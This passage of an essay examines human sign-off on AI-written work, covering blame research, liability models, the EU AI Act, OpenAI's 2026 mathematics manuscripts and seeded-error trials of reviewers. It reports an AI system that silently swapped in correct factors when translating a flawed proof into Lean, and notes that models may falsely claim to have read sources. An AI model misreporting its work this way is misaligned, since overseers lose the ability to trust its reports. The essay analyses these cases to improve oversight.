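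*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, describes experiments in which participants considered decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare whose results suggested racial bias. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI system had given input, by about as much as when a human adviser had. These results point in the opposite direction from Elish's argument, which implies that observers will blame the nearest human too much.

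This result is slightly odd, because the participants expected algorithms to be less accurate in these fields, and someone who relies on a source they should distrust arguably deserves more blame. It doesn't rule out a crumple zone, though. The participants may still have held the person more responsible than was fair. They were also strangers judging a described decision, with no reason to protect a company, whereas an employer looking for the cause of an expensive mistake may have one.

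Douer and Meyer (2022), in *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, studied pairs in which one person made decisions with an automated aid and the other watched. Users and observers had similar views of how capable the person and the system were. But users tended to attribute bad outcomes to the system more than to their own limits, while observers took too little account of the system's abilities when judging users.

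After a failed sign-off, the signer sees the failure as a user and the manager sees it as an observer, so they can sincerely disagree about who was at fault. A record made at the time is more reliable than their later recollections. If the record shows that the signer received the draft at four o'clock and had no access to the accounts, the manager doesn't have to guess how much she could have done.

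Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argue in *Generative AI entails a credit–blame asymmetry* that people who use AI may deserve little credit for good text, because they put in little effort or skill, but still deserve blame for bad text if they were careless. Their argument is ethical rather than experimental. If readers and managers think the same way, a signer would get almost no credit for sound reports and all the criticism for a flawed one. That would give the best experts another reason to decline to sign.

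### Who should pay

Compensation, unlike blame, has to be divided. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) uses a mathematical model to examine whether the law should make the developer or the operator pay when an AI system causes harm. The operator is the person who uses the system to decide whether to do something risky, such as going ahead with a bridge design.

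In the model, the system is reliable with probability *p*. When it is reliable, its recommendation is right, and when it is hallucinating, its recommendation is no better than a coin toss:

**chance that the recommendation is right = p + (1 − p)/2 = (1 + p)/2**

If *p* is 0.8, the recommendation is right 90% of the time. The developer can spend money to raise *p*, but the operator can't see how much it spent. The operator can pay to check the recommendation, which reveals some but not all of the hallucinations.

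If the operator pays for any harm, the operator has the right incentive to check, but the developer has too little reason to improve the system. If the developer pays, the reverse tends to happen. As a simplified example with invented numbers, suppose 10% of reports contain an error that costs £20,000, and a £500 check finds half of these errors.

**expected saving from a check = 0.10 × 0.5 × £20,000 = £1,000**

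An employer that has to pay for the errors will pay for the check. If the developer pays for the errors instead, checking saves the employer no money, though it may protect its reputation. If a better model cuts the error rate to 4%, the expected saving from checking falls to £400, and even an employer that has to pay for the errors will stop checking.

De Chiara and colleagues conclude that operators should be liable only when checking is critical and liability makes them check. Once the technology is accurate enough to be used without checking, the developer should be liable, because that leads it to make the system even more accurate. They also find that better initial technology can stop operators from checking when checking is still worthwhile, and that operators who are better at checking can lead the developer to make a less accurate system.

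These results are theoretical and use no data on real operators. The model also treats the operator as a single decision-maker, but an organisation can be liable while the person who checks its reports earns a fixed salary. Making Holt's employer pay improves the checking only if the employer responds by giving her more time. If it responds by adding her name to the cover, the incentive shifts to Holt, who has the least money to spend on checking.

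### How the EU AI Act divides oversight

Articles 14 and 26 of the EU's AI Act divide responsibility for overseeing high-risk AI systems, which include some used in education, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under Article 14, the provider, which develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively, and must enable them to stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, the deployer, which uses the system, must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The EU has postponed these duties to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

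The division makes sense because a provider can't set a reviewer's hours and a deployer usually can't retrain the model. But Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, argue that it doesn't match the causes of automation bias. How carefully people check depends on the screen and the instructions, which the provider controls, but also on the workload, the training and the working environment, which the deployer controls. Yet the Act mentions automation bias only in the provider's duties.

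A provider could therefore warn reviewers not to trust the software too much, and a deployer could still give each of them 15 hours to do 50 hours of reading. Laux and Ruschemeier think that courts can read the two articles together, so that deployers also have to make reviewers aware of the bias as far as they control its causes. This interpretation is plausible, but Article 26 doesn't state it explicitly, so a deployer might dispute it.

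They also worry that providers will treat a warning as enough to meet their duty. A warning can help, since participants in Kupfer and colleagues' experiment checked more when they learned that the system could make errors. But a sentence in a manual takes the provider almost no effort to add, and it doesn't give a tired reviewer more time.

The duty would be difficult to enforce. A reviewer who accepts one wrong recommendation may have trusted the machine too much or may have made an ordinary mistake, and it usually takes many decisions to establish a bias. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine records of the oversight, including when reviewers made each decision. If a reviewer approved a 50-page document four minutes after opening it, an expert could infer that the review was inadequate without knowing what the reviewer was thinking.

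Sometimes the parties don't even agree on what an error is. In one of their examples, an AI system picks candidates for job interviews, and its provider treats the selection as unfair if one group's success rate is less than 80% of another's. The system selects three of ten women and four of ten men:

**0.30 ÷ 0.40 = 75%**

A list of job candidates may be unfair by the AI provider's statistical measure, but the employer might look at the candidates and decide the list is fair. European discrimination law relies less on such statistics than on context. A reviewer who approves the list could therefore be right by one standard and wrong by another, so the deployer needs to tell reviewers which standard to apply.

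If providers try to reduce automation bias by encouraging reviewers to overrule the system more often, reviewers may also reject correct outputs. Those mistakes harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

### OpenAI's 722 mathematics manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI tested most of these roles at once by publishing 722 mathematics manuscripts from an unreleased model. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the manuscripts form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation in which the model received about 4,000 problems. Nearly all of the manuscripts came from a single AI agent answering a single prompt, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*.

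OpenAI was the developer, the employer and the curator. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* explains that the company published the results it judged significant enough. It is less clear who did the prompting. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions and suggested that the model had posed them itself.

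The curation makes the model's record hard to judge. If each family answers one problem, OpenAI published results for about 9% of the problems. The mathematician Andrew Sutherland wants OpenAI to also publish the problems the model failed to solve. Without them, an outsider can't tell how often the model produces a convincing but wrong proof.

Only about 42% of the manuscripts' main results had a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a formal proof. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports a company representative's statement that OpenAI published about half of the results without full verification. The two figures may count different things.

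Even a successful check doesn't show that the manuscript people read is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) demonstrate this in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, using the true theorem that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave an AI system a false proof that relied on factoring the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². This factorisation is wrong because at *x* = 0 the original expression equals 1 and the factored one equals −1. When they asked the system to translate the proof into Lean, it quietly used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean accepted that proof, even though the written one was still wrong.

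They found similar mismatches in an earlier OpenAI result, the September proof about the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. In one place, the paper's claimed bound depends on four extra derivatives of a function, but the closest Lean theorem needs five, so it is weaker. They do not say the paper's proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*.

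Bastounis and colleagues also prove that resolving the ambiguities of written mathematics is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no automatic translator can be perfect for every text. A mathematician can still compare one particular theorem with its Lean version, and this is where a human reviewer is most useful. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* points out that, for a smaller release in August, OpenAI listed twelve main results with the exact Lean statement of each. A reviewer could check those twelve statements instead of reading 249 pages, provided the definitions behind them were also right.

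OpenAI's staff chose the results and organised the files, and somebody edited the write-up of the result about the Riemann zeta function to make it more readable. OpenAI also consulted an independent panel, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, on how to release the work. The panel did not endorse the findings, but a reader who sees its name near the release could easily mistake its advice on publication for a review of the proofs.

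Checking continued after publication. On 7 October OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error, which invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems that stumped researchers* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. OpenAI says its own audit found the problems, while Infobae credits outside experts. If OpenAI's version is right, the audit could presumably have happened a day or two earlier.

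No independent mathematicians had verified the whole collection before its release. The results without a Lean version had only OpenAI's own review, and OpenAI warned that some of them could contain errors. According to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field. He considered seven relevant, and only one had been formally verified.

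| Question | Result with a Lean version | Result without one |
|---|---|---|
| Does the formal theorem follow from its assumptions? | Lean checked it | There is no formal theorem |
| Does the formal theorem match the written one? | A person has to compare them | There is nothing to compare |
| Is the written proof right? | Lean does not settle it | A person has to read it |
| Is the result new and important? | OpenAI made a first judgment, and specialists have to confirm it | The same |

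If each family has one main result, about 216 of these results had no Lean version. A specialist who took a week to read each one would need more than four years, and specialists often need months for a major result. Mathematicians outside OpenAI will have to do most of this reading, although the company has promised to fund workshops and conferences.

OpenAI had given its earlier results more human attention than its August release. In May it announced a single geometry proof that outside mathematicians had checked and explained in a companion paper (OpenAI's *model disproves discrete geometry conjecture*). For the August release, OpenAI said in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* that the model had generated the arguments and that the company took responsibility for their correctness. A spokesperson told Scientific American that OpenAI was meeting the standards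 generally expected of human mathematicians.

That is a sensible way to divide credit and responsibility, because it identifies who answers for the proofs without crediting a person with inventing them. A promise to answer for the work is harder to keep for 722 manuscripts than for ten results. In October OpenAI described the manuscripts as raw research data, warned of possible errors and promised quick fixes. This was honest, and it gave specialists early access to work that Sutherland expects to be mostly correct or fixable. But readers had to work out for themselves which manuscripts to trust.

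Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell, said that OpenAI should have announced the Lean-verified manuscripts first. This would have delayed the others, but it would have given specialists a much shorter list to begin with. OpenAI could have published the rest later, each labelled with who or what had checked it.

Later that month OpenAI went to the other extreme. It announced a proof about Yang-Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, but kept all 1,147 pages private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with them. The committee wants to be convinced that the proof is correct before releasing it. Unlike many signers, it can withhold the work. But nobody else can look for errors the committee misses, and because OpenAI announced the proof before the committee had decided, the public was given a claim it couldn't check.

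### What an AI system can answer for

An AI system can make a signer's work much easier by recording where each part of a document came from. For the bus report, this record could include the prompt, the sources the software opened and the passage behind each figure. OpenAI did part of this for its manuscripts by publishing corrections as new versions and keeping the old ones public. But it published neither the prompts nor the model's name, so readers could learn much more about how a proof changed after its release than about how it was produced.

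A system can also mark which claims are uncertain, but this helps only if it is less confident when it is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini was no less confident when it was wrong.

Disclosing what no person has checked is useful. According to noze, the files for OpenAI's August release gave their review status as "agent-reviewed". Mathematicians can see from this label that software did the reviewing and that they should not mistake it for peer review.

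A model's statements about its own work can be false, so somebody needs to check a claim such as "I read all 58 sources". An automatic log of the files the model opened is better evidence, because the model doesn't write the log, but opening a file doesn't guarantee that the model used it correctly.

Developers ask for some of this behaviour in their published guidelines. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, describes the standards of a good professional, including being honest about what one did and didn't do and working carefully even if nobody will check. In its Model Spec, OpenAI tells its models to express uncertainty when that uncertainty should affect what the user does. These documents describe what the companies want, so a signer still has to find out how often the models comply.

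A model's name is still not equivalent to a person's signature. Holt can lose her job next year over a report she signs today, and she knows this when she decides whether to check another source. A model has no job, licence or savings to lose, and its developer may have replaced it before anyone discovers an error. Holt can also explain what she did and why, whereas a model asked why it cited a nonexistent book may generate a plausible explanation unrelated to how the citation arose.

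Only the developer can retrain a model that makes too many mistakes. Although the training may use what is called a reward, it is closer to repair than to punishment, because it can improve the next draft even if the model never expected to be held accountable for the last one.

The model's name can still be useful, but readers learn very little from it without a published record of that version's errors. The same version may write many thousands of reports, so researchers could measure its error rate far more precisely than Holt's. If readers know that a version invents 2% of its references, they can judge how carefully to check them.

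A prompt could also state that Anna Holt will personally answer for any errors. The model itself would face no penalty, so any effect would have to come from patterns it learned in training, such as an association between named professionals and careful writing. An organisation could test this easily by giving the same model 100 tasks with and without the sentence and counting the false references. It should also count the true and useful claims in each draft, because the sentence might only lead the model to make fewer claims.

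## Testing whether a sign-off improves quality

Testing whether signing her name makes Anna Holt more careful takes more planning than testing a language model. A model can repeat a task 100 times without remembering its earlier attempts, but Holt would remember a bus report she had already checked. Many organisations rely instead on figures they already collect, such as how often signers approve drafts.

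### Why the usual figures mislead

An override rate is the share of AI drafts that a reviewer rejects or corrects. A low rate could mean that the drafts are good or that nobody is reading them. In an invented example, two organisations each review 1,000 drafts and stop 20 of them.

| | Drafts with a serious error | Faulty drafts stopped | Sound drafts stopped | Override rate | Faulty drafts released |
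|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good drafts, careful reviewers | 20 | 16 | 4 | 2% | 4 |
| Poor drafts, careless reviewers | 200 | 18 | 2 | 2% | 182 |

A high override rate is no easier to interpret, because reviewers may be fixing real errors or rewriting sentences that were fine. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can introduce new errors.

Approval rates have the same problem. Jarmak describes a reviewer who approves every database query, but only after correcting its time window or target. The approval rate is 100%, yet the software would keep making the same mistake if nobody corrected it. She recommends recording what reviewers change and what happens after release. If approvals without changes become more common while staff also have to undo more releases, the reviewers are probably approving too easily. A long queue can cause this, as can the productivity targets Gaube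 and colleagues describe, which reward people for accepting AI output quickly.

Readers can complain only about the errors they find. Complaints may even rise after an organisation starts publishing its signers' names, because readers then know whom to write to.

Asking signers what they think of the procedure can also mislead. Jarmak cites a 199-participant experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that tested ways of making people think before accepting an AI system's advice. The methods reduced overreliance on the advice, but participants liked the most effective ones least. An organisation that chooses checks by staff preference may therefore drop the most effective ones.

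### Checking that a refusal stops the release

Before testing the signers, an organisation should test whether their decisions have any effect. Jarmak built a queue that was supposed to hold an AI agent's actions until a person approved them. An audit found that some scripts kept running when a component was missing, so actions could go ahead without approval. She recommends testing such a queue in a contained environment by disabling each part in turn and trying rejections, timeouts and outdated approvals.

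Holt's employer could run a similar test in an afternoon with a dummy report and a dummy client address. Holt refuses to sign, and her colleagues see whether the report goes out on Friday anyway. Then she signs a second report, somebody changes a figure in it, and they see whether her old signature stays attached. If the unsigned report goes out or the old signature stays, the employer should fix that before considering whose name is on the cover.

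### How to seed errors

Researchers who added eight weaknesses to a *BMJ* paper could count the ones reviewers missed. An organisation can do the same by planting errors in its own drafts.

The best source of realistic errors for the test is the organisation's own list of past mistakes. For a bus report, these might include an invented book by a real academic, a total that doesn't match its rows, and a quotation that has lost the word "not". *Mentored peer review of standardized manuscripts*, a trial that taught trainee doctors to review papers, offers a more formal model. Each manuscript contained ten deliberate errors, chosen to fit a fixed list of topics in statistics and research methods, and the papers' authors gave permission beforehand.

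It helps to include a few blatant errors that anyone who read the page would notice. If reviewers miss those, they probably aren't reading, which is a failure of examination in the detection formula. If they catch the blatant errors but miss the subtle ones, the problem is more likely recognition.

The planted errors should not stand out. A planted reference, for example, needs the same font and citation style as the references around it. Whoever plants the errors should keep the list from the reviewers, and some drafts should contain no planted errors.

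The safest way to keep planted errors out of the released report is to plant them in a copy, leave the original draft untouched, and transfer the reviewer's corrections to the original. A signature on the copy can't count as a sign-off, so Holt should see the list of planted errors afterwards and sign the clean version. A second person should compare the two versions before anything goes to the client. If the deadline is too tight for this, the organisation can plant the errors in an old report that it will never release again.

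**The test should score both catches and false alarms.** A reviewer catches an error by correcting it or identifying it specifically, so a note such as "please check the references" shouldn't count. A false alarm is any correct passage that the reviewer deleted or made wrong. If scorers didn't record these, a reviewer could get a perfect score by deleting the whole report.

The results also give a rough estimate of how many real errors the draft contained:

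**estimated real errors = real errors found ÷ share of seeded errors caught**

Suppose a reviewer catches 8 of 20 errors planted in a draft, or 40%, and also finds 6 real ones. The draft probably contained about 15 real errors (6 ÷ 0.4), so about 9 remain. This assumes the real errors were as easy to find as the planted ones. If they were harder to find, more than 9 remain.

Catch rates in such tests can be low. *Keep calm and carry on* describes a study in which researchers put nine major and five minor errors into each of three accepted papers and sent them to more than 600 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine major errors, depending on the paper. The papers had already been published, so the researchers removed the authors' names and other identifying details, according to *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials*.

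Few researchers measure reviewing by planting errors in a manuscript and counting how many the reviewer finds. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review* examined 22 randomised trials, and only two of them used manuscripts with added errors. The other 20 used ordinary submissions.

### How airports do it

Airports have seeded errors into everyday work for years. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software that inserts a pre-recorded X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag. The security officer, or screener, decides whether the bag is safe, and the software records the decision and gives feedback. At many airports, EU rules require screeners who detect less than a minimum share of the inserted images to retrain and pass a test before they return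 to work.

The researchers asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of these images from one European airport. The screeners judged that 24% looked artificial, for example because a bomb lay at an odd angle or seemed to pass through the heel of a shoe. They judged 26% to be unrealistic scenarios, such as a gun lying in plain view on top of a small purse. About a third of the images had at least one of these faults. The figure was 65% when the software had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray and 8% when it had projected it onto a bag.

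Screeners at this airport detected 88% of the projected threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues think such scores probably overstate how many real threats screeners would detect, because the unrealistic images are generally easier to detect. Screeners might also learn to look for signs of image editing instead of weapons. The scores are more useful for comparing screeners, since those who do better on projected threats also do better on a certification test.

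Document reviewers, too, could learn to tell planted errors from real ones, especially if the same colleague writes all the planted ones. An organisation can test for this by mixing ten planted errors with ten real ones from old AI drafts and asking a few people to guess which were planted. If they are right much more than half the time, the planted errors need to be more realistic.

Projected threats also make threats seem more common than they are. Airports want this effect because people tend to miss things they rarely see, but it makes the hit rate a poor guide to how well the same screeners would do without planted threats. An organisation that seeds errors for one week and then stops will probably overestimate how many errors its reviewers catch during the rest of the year. Planting a few errors all year would give a better estimate and might keep reviewers alert.

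Staff may also come to resent the system. Bassetti (2018), in *Airport security contradictions*, studied security staff at an Italian airport for about two years and describes a change involving projected threats whose unforeseen effects could increase workers' resistance. Riz à Porta and colleagues expect screeners to find the feedback more valid, and probably more motivating, if fewer images look unrealistic.

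Reviewers who feel tricked may suspect that every odd sentence is a trap set by management. Their employer should tell them beforehand that some drafts will contain planted errors, without saying which ones. This may make them more careful for a while, although van Rooyen, Godlee and Evans found in a trial of journal reviewers that knowing about the study had no apparent effect. While testing whether named sign-off improves quality, the employer should also promise not to use anyone's score in appraisals. If a low score could lead to retraining, as at airports, the fear of retraining might hide any effect of the name.

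### A trial that isolates the name

The simplest way to test whether naming the signer helps would be to add a name to every report and see whether reviewers catch more of the errors planted in the drafts than before. But other things might have changed in the meantime, such as the difficulty of the drafts. A difference-in-differences comparison with another department would help, but randomly assigning reviewers to sign by name or not is better because, as *The present and future of peer review* notes, random assignment largely removes such biases.

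The trial needs three groups:

- The organisation publishes the reviewer's name with the finished report.
- The organisation records the reviewer's name in its own files and doesn't publish it.
- Nobody attaches a name. The reviewer works under a random code, and only an outside researcher can link it to a person.

Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of a public audience, and comparing the second and third shows the effect of being traceable at work. A trial with only published and anonymous reviewers could not separate these effects, so the organisation might publish everyone's name when an internal record would have worked just as well.

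Everything except the use of the reviewer's name has to be the same, including the drafts, the planted errors, the instructions, the wording of the approval and the time limit. The limit should be generous, because named reviewers can't spend longer on a report if everyone has to stop after an hour. No reviewer should expect an interview about how they checked the work, since that expectation may have a stronger effect than the name. It is worth testing in a separate trial.

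Reviewers in the first group might relax if they know the planted errors will never appear in print under their names. But they can't tell which errors are planted, so they still have to look for all of them.

The scorers should count both catches and correct text that reviewers wrongly changed. They shouldn't know which group a reviewer belongs to. The organisation should also record how long each review took, who refused to take part and which reports the reviewers withheld. A withheld report should count as a catch only if the reviewer identified the error, because otherwise the most nervous reviewers would appear to be the best.

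If more people refuse to review when their names will be published, the named group can catch fewer errors in total even if its reviewers catch more on average. *A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* cites a survey in which 75% of respondents favoured anonymity for reviewers and 17% opposed it. Suppose an organisation invites 60 people to each group and gives each one a draft with ten planted errors. In the group whose names will be published, 45 accept and catch 30% of the errors, for a total of 135. In the unnamed group, 56 accept and catch 25%, for a total of 140.

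People should learn their group only after random assignment, and the organisation should report results both for everyone it invited and for those who took part. The comparison among those who took part is less reliable, because people willing to sign publicly may have been better reviewers from the start.

### How many reviewers the trial needs

Suppose unnamed reviewers catch 20% of seeded errors, and the organisation wants to know whether naming them raises this to 30%. To calculate how large the trial must be, it also has to choose a significance level and a power. The usual significance level is 5%, which gives the trial a 5% chance of showing an effect if naming reviewers has none. The usual power is 80%, which gives it an 80% chance of detecting the effect if naming them does raise the catch rate to 30%.

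The calculation first treats every seeded error as a separate test:

**errors per group = (1.96 × √(2 × 0.25 × 0.75) + 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7))² ÷ (0.3 − 0.2)² ≈ 293.2**

Rounding up gives 294 errors per group. The numbers 1.96 and 0.842 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and 80% power. The first square root measures how much the results would vary by chance if both groups caught 25% of errors, the average of the two rates. The second does the same if one group catches 20% and the other 30%. Because the formula divides by the square of the difference, smaller effects require many more errors to detect. Detecting a rise from 20% to 25% would require about 1,094 per group.

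But 294 errors are only enough if each one goes to a different reviewer. If each reviewer gets ten, their results are related, because a careful person will tend to catch several and a tired one may miss them all. Statisticians describe this with a correlation. At 0, knowing that a reviewer caught one error doesn't help to predict whether they caught another. At 1, each reviewer catches all ten or none, so ten errors provide no more information than one. A correlation of 0.1 is a plausible assumption, and a small pilot could check it. The required number of errors then has to be multiplied by:

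**1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9**

That makes 294 × 1.9 ≈ 559 errors per group, or 56 reviewers with ten errors each.

Giving each reviewer more errors reduces the number of reviewers, but not by much:

| Seeded errors per reviewer | Multiplier | Reviewers per group |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 83 |
| 10 | 1.9 | 56 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 43 |

Twenty errors in one report would also make many reviewers suspicious.

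Comparing every pair of groups takes more than 56 people per group (168 in total), because three comparisons, each at the 5% level, carry a well above 5% chance of at least one false positive. A simple correction is to divide the 5% by three and use about 1.7% for each comparison. This changes the 1.96 in the formula to 2.394, which raises the requirement to 392 errors before the multiplier and 75 reviewers per group after it, or 225 in total. If 35% of the people asked to be named decline, as in one of the *BMJ* trials, the organisation has to invite about 116 people to get 75.

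Few organisations have that many reviewers. Several could run the trial together, or each reviewer could check one report with a name and another without. The second design needs far fewer people because it compares each reviewer with themselves. Under the same assumptions, with ten errors in each report, comparing two conditions would take about 27 reviewers instead of 112 in two separate groups. Half should start with the named report and half with the unnamed one, and each report should appear equally often in both conditions. However, reviewers in this design may guess the purpose of the trial, or stay careful on the second report because they were careful on the first.

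A firm with only ten reviewers can't measure the effect of a name this way, but it can still estimate what share of errors its review catches. If the reviewers catch 20 of 100 seeded errors, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 9% to 31%. That range is wide, but even at the top of it the review misses most errors.

### What to do with the result

The organisation should decide before the trial what it will do in response to each possible result, because otherwise a manager who likes signatures can find a reason to keep them whatever the trial shows.

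Naming reviewers is worthwhile if the named reviewers catch more errors without damaging more of the correct text or refusing too often. If recording the names internally works about as well as publishing them, the organisation can leave them unpublished and avoid some of the refusals.

If all three groups catch few errors, the organisation should change the review itself. Reviewers who miss even the obvious errors probably need fewer reports or more time. Those who miss only the subtle ones may need the cited sources beside the draft or help from a colleague who knows the subject.

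If naming signers adds delay or refusals without catching more errors, the organisation should drop the names. The same applies to other steps, such as a second signature. Jarmak warns that a label identifying AI-written code may have produced only a ritual if it makes reviewers more active without improving their repairs. Where the law requires a signature, the organisation has to keep it but shouldn't count it as a check.

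A result that isn't statistically significant doesn't rule out an improvement. Suppose the trial has 56 reviewers in each group, and the named reviewers catch 22% of errors while the unnamed ones catch 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −5 to +9 percentage points, so a 10-point rise is unlikely, but a 5-point rise is still quite possible.

Even a clear improvement may not justify the extra reviewing time. In the trial, a reviewer who catches 30% of ten errors instead of 20% finds one more error per report. But if only 5% of real drafts contain a serious error, 200 drafts contain about ten, so the same improvement catches one more error in 200 reports. If signing by name adds half an hour to each review, catching that one error takes 100 extra hours. This would be worthwhile for reports on bridge safety, but probably not for internal newsletters.

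The effect may also fade. Jarmak warns that a check that works in an experiment can later lead experienced reviewers to type in meaningless answers. An organisation that keeps requiring a named signer should therefore repeat the test after about six months, with new planted errors.
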